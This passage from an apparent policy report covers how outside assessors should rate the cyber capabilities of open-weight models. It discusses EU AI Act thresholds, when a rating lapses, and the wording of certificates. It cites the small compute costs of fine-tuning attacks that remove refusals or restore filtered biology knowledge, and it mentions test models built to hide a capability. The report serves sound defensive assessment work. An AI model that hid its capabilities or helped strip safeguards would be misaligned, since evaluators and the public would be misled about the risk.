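Developers usually want time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a delay. The delay is worthwhile before the weights are public because a fix reaches every copy. Once the weights are public, it mostly keeps buyers uninformed, though the assessor should still leave out details that would help an attacker.

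### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, and adds more if the model poses what the law calls systemic risk. Tse and colleagues note that, under the accompanying Code of Practice, providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if the weights are open.

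The Act requires evaluation but doesn't require outsiders to do it. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, with two exceptions. The first, which resembles the relative thresholds in DeepSeek's policy, is for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one already judged acceptable. The second is for a company that searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Such a company must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

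People who modify a model can become providers themselves if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The practical test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission can revise the guidelines, so anyone modifying a model should check the current version.

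A third of the original training compute is far more than it takes to make a model dangerous. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million chip-hours, so a modifier would have to use more than 700,000 chip-hours, at a cost of about $2.1 million, to pass that threshold. The skilled developer's $17,000 would cover less than 1% of that cost, and even an attacker with $1 million, the bottom of the range OpenAI assumed, could pay for less than half.

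The gap is even larger for restoring filtered knowledge. Each *Deep Ignorance* model was trained on 550 billion tokens, a third of which is about 183 billion. The attack that some researchers consider enough to restore the missing biology used 305 million tokens, about 600 times fewer than that third. For the filtered protein models, restoration took at most about 0.4% of the computing used in the original training.

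The Commission's threshold is much too high to determine when a capability rating lapses. A certifier should use the attack budget instead, because a derivative can exceed that budget while its maker remains far below the legal threshold. The Commission's threshold does make sense for its own purpose, since it spares a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its letters from having to do a model developer's paperwork.

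### When the rating lapses

Brundage and colleagues want certificates to stay valid only while their assumptions hold. Each certificate would list those assumptions and the changes that require a new evaluation. They worry mainly about companies updating a model after an audit. With an open-weight model, the tested file never changes, but attacks on it become easier and more effective.

A certificate for an open-weight model can tie the rating to the file's hash and list events like these.

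| Event | What happens to the rating |
|---|---|
| Someone compresses the model or adds a cheap adapter | The copy inherits the rating, minus what its maker spent |
| Someone exceeds the budget, uses data the certificate excludes or won't disclose what they did | The copy has no rating |
| A researcher publishes a cheaper attack, useful new training data or a better hacking tool | The assessor re-tests the original |
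| A successor with the same base passes the threshold | The assessor re-tests the original |
| Someone gets the rated model past the threshold within the budget | The assessor withdraws the rating |
| Someone finds an error in the test | The assessor suspends the rating until they have corrected it |

GLM-5.3 is one such successor, and its results are a good reason to re-test GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues add that developers should re-test after a material change in training data, training methods, model design, tools or release method. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change has to be to require a re-test, so the assessor has to set the limits in advance.

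Because assessors won't notice every relevant event, the certificate also needs an expiry date. Suppose an assessor spends $S$ on the strongest retraining attempt, certifies the model against a budget of $B$, and expects the cost of an attack to halve every $h$ months. An attacker with $B$ will be able to match the assessor's attempt after

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{S}{B}$$

months. If the assessor of Heron spends $34,000, certifies against $17,000 and assumes that costs halve every six months, the rating should expire after six months. If they spend only $17,000, $t$ is zero, so the certificate has no margin for falling costs at all. The halving time is a guess, and a sudden breakthrough could make the rating wrong much sooner, which is why the list of events is necessary too.

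Derivatives are hard to trace. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, but it also shows 410,074 downloads in the previous month, and nobody knows how many of those copies people modified privately. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for inferring a derivative's base model and for marking the weights so that copies remain recognisable. People can defeat both with some effort.

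A safer rule is to treat every derivative as unrated until its maker shows that it qualifies. The maker would publish the parent's hash, the amount spent, the data used and any other models merged in. A dishonest maker could still lie, but a missing record would be enough to warn a buyer. Hosting sites could display the rating on the original model's page and leave it off derivatives that have no such record. The assessor should also keep a public page with each certificate's current status, because a buyer may find a copy of a certificate long after it has lapsed.

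### Two specimen statements

Constantin reports that OpenAI's principles define a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, with its risks, conditions, assumptions and limits stated. The following statement about Heron-27B doesn't meet that definition.

> We certify that Heron-27B is safe for open release. Our independent experts tested it extensively and found no dangerous cyber capabilities. The model refuses 98% of harmful requests. This certificate covers all versions of Heron.

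An assessor with the same results could defend this one.

> We tested the Heron-27B file whose hash appears below. As of 1 December 2026, we do not expect anyone spending up to $17,000 on retraining, with public data and standard security software, to get it to break into 10% or more of practice networks like those in the annex. This assumes that no other model does the work. We retrained the model in several ways, spending $34,000 on the strongest attempt. The best version broke into one of 60 networks. At 95% confidence, its true rate is below 7.7%, but that figure does not allow for attacks we did not try. We think a much better version is unlikely within the $17,000 budget, for reasons given in the annex. The same procedure found the capability in 18 of 20 models that we had built to hide it, and we expect it to miss more cases in ordinary models. Because we had the weights but no training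 records, this statement does not cover attacks by Heron's maker or anyone the maker helps. We did not test biological or chemical risks, or Heron working together with other models. A derivative is covered only if its maker discloses the data and spending and stays within the limits above. This statement expires on 1 June 2027, or earlier if an event listed in the annex occurs. Heron's maker paid us a fixed fee, agreed in advance, and read the statement before publication but requested no redactions.

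Calling a model "safe for open release" means deciding that its risk is acceptable, which depends on the model's benefits and on how well the people exposed to the risk can defend themselves. An assessor who has run one cyber test can't make that decision for everyone. A defensible rating therefore covers only the kind of attack the assessor tested and lists the important risks they didn't test.

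An assessor could write "found no dangerous cyber capabilities" after sending fifty prompts or after retraining the model for a month. That wording also leaves out the one network that Heron broke into. The second statement gives the number of successes, the budget and the threshold, so a reader who considers 10% too high can decide not to rely on it.

The second statement doesn't mention refusals. The 98% refusal rate is accurate but irrelevant, because an attacker would remove the refusals first. Putting it next to a claim about capability could make a buyer think the refusals are part of the reason the model is safe.

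A rating for "all versions of Heron" includes derivatives that nobody has made yet, however much training they get. Defensible wording ties the rating to a hash and covers a derivative only if its maker can account for the changes.

The results from the 20 control models give readers a way to judge whether the test would have found the capability, which the phrase "tested it extensively" does not. The assessor warns that those models were probably easier to catch than ordinary ones. The assessor also separates the statistical limit of 7.7% from the judgement that a much better attack does not exist.

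In the first statement, the assessors describe themselves as "independent". The second instead gives the facts about payment and redaction, so readers can judge for themselves whether a fixed fee from Heron's maker matters. The first statement also has no date, so a buyer could still rely on it in 2030.

Few people will read the longer statement in full, and a hosting site may have room for only one line. The assessor should write that line too, because otherwise somebody else will probably shorten the statement to "certified safe". For Heron, the line could be "Breaks into under 10% of test networks after up to $17,000 of retraining; original file only; expires 1 June 2027."
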